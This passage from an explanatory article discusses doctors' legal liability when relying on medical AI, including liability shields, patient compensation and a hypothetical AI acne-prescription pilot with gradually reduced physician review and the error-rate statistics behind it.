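However, a broad liability shield could make reliance worse. In the earlier calculation from the brain-bleed experiment, overriding an AI was legally safer if the AI had less than about a 41 per cent chance of being right. If doctors could never be liable for following the AI, following it would always be legally safer, and even a doctor who was 90 per cent sure it was wrong would take a legal risk by overriding it. To avoid this, the law would also have to protect reasonable overrides.

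Whether the shield applies also depends on what "as intended" means. Decision-support software that avoids FDA device regulation is supposed to let doctors review its advice independently. A doctor who accepts the advice without reviewing it is arguably not using the software as intended, so the shield would not apply. If legislators instead counted any ordinary use as intended, doctors would have less legal reason to check the advice, even when they could easily do so.

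Patients could lose compensation too. If a doctor is immune and the maker has a licence like the one in the Alabama case, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Immunity for doctors would therefore need to be paired with a workable claim against the maker or the hospital.

Agreeing on who should take over that responsibility will be difficult. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for anyone else to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible", but that is a better argument for shared liability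 than for immunity.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

The AMA also opposes treating AI as a doctor, and *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes the AMA's new policy on the technology's limits. Utah is already running a pilot that lets an AI renew prescriptions, to test how much of a doctor's work it can do. Suppose a state also let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

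Suppose too that doctors reviewed these prescriptions less closely as the trial went on:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This resembles the way a hospital might supervise a new doctor, and bases trust on a record of performance, but the record is short. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of not occurring in the first 500.

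The physicians may also miss some mistakes. They review a decision the AI has already made, so their approval is weaker evidence than a prescription they chose before seeing the AI's. The state could test this by asking some physicians to prescribe first and then comparing the results.

Acne is a sensible condition for such a trial because the treatments are limited and patients can see whether their skin improves. If the company behind the AI collects those results, it will have feedback that radiologists often lack after clearing a scan. The legal position becomes less familiar after the 500th patient, when most prescriptions will involve no decision by a physician. A patient harmed by such a prescription would have no doctor's judgment to challenge, and would probably have to claim against the company for how it designed, tested or monitored the AI.
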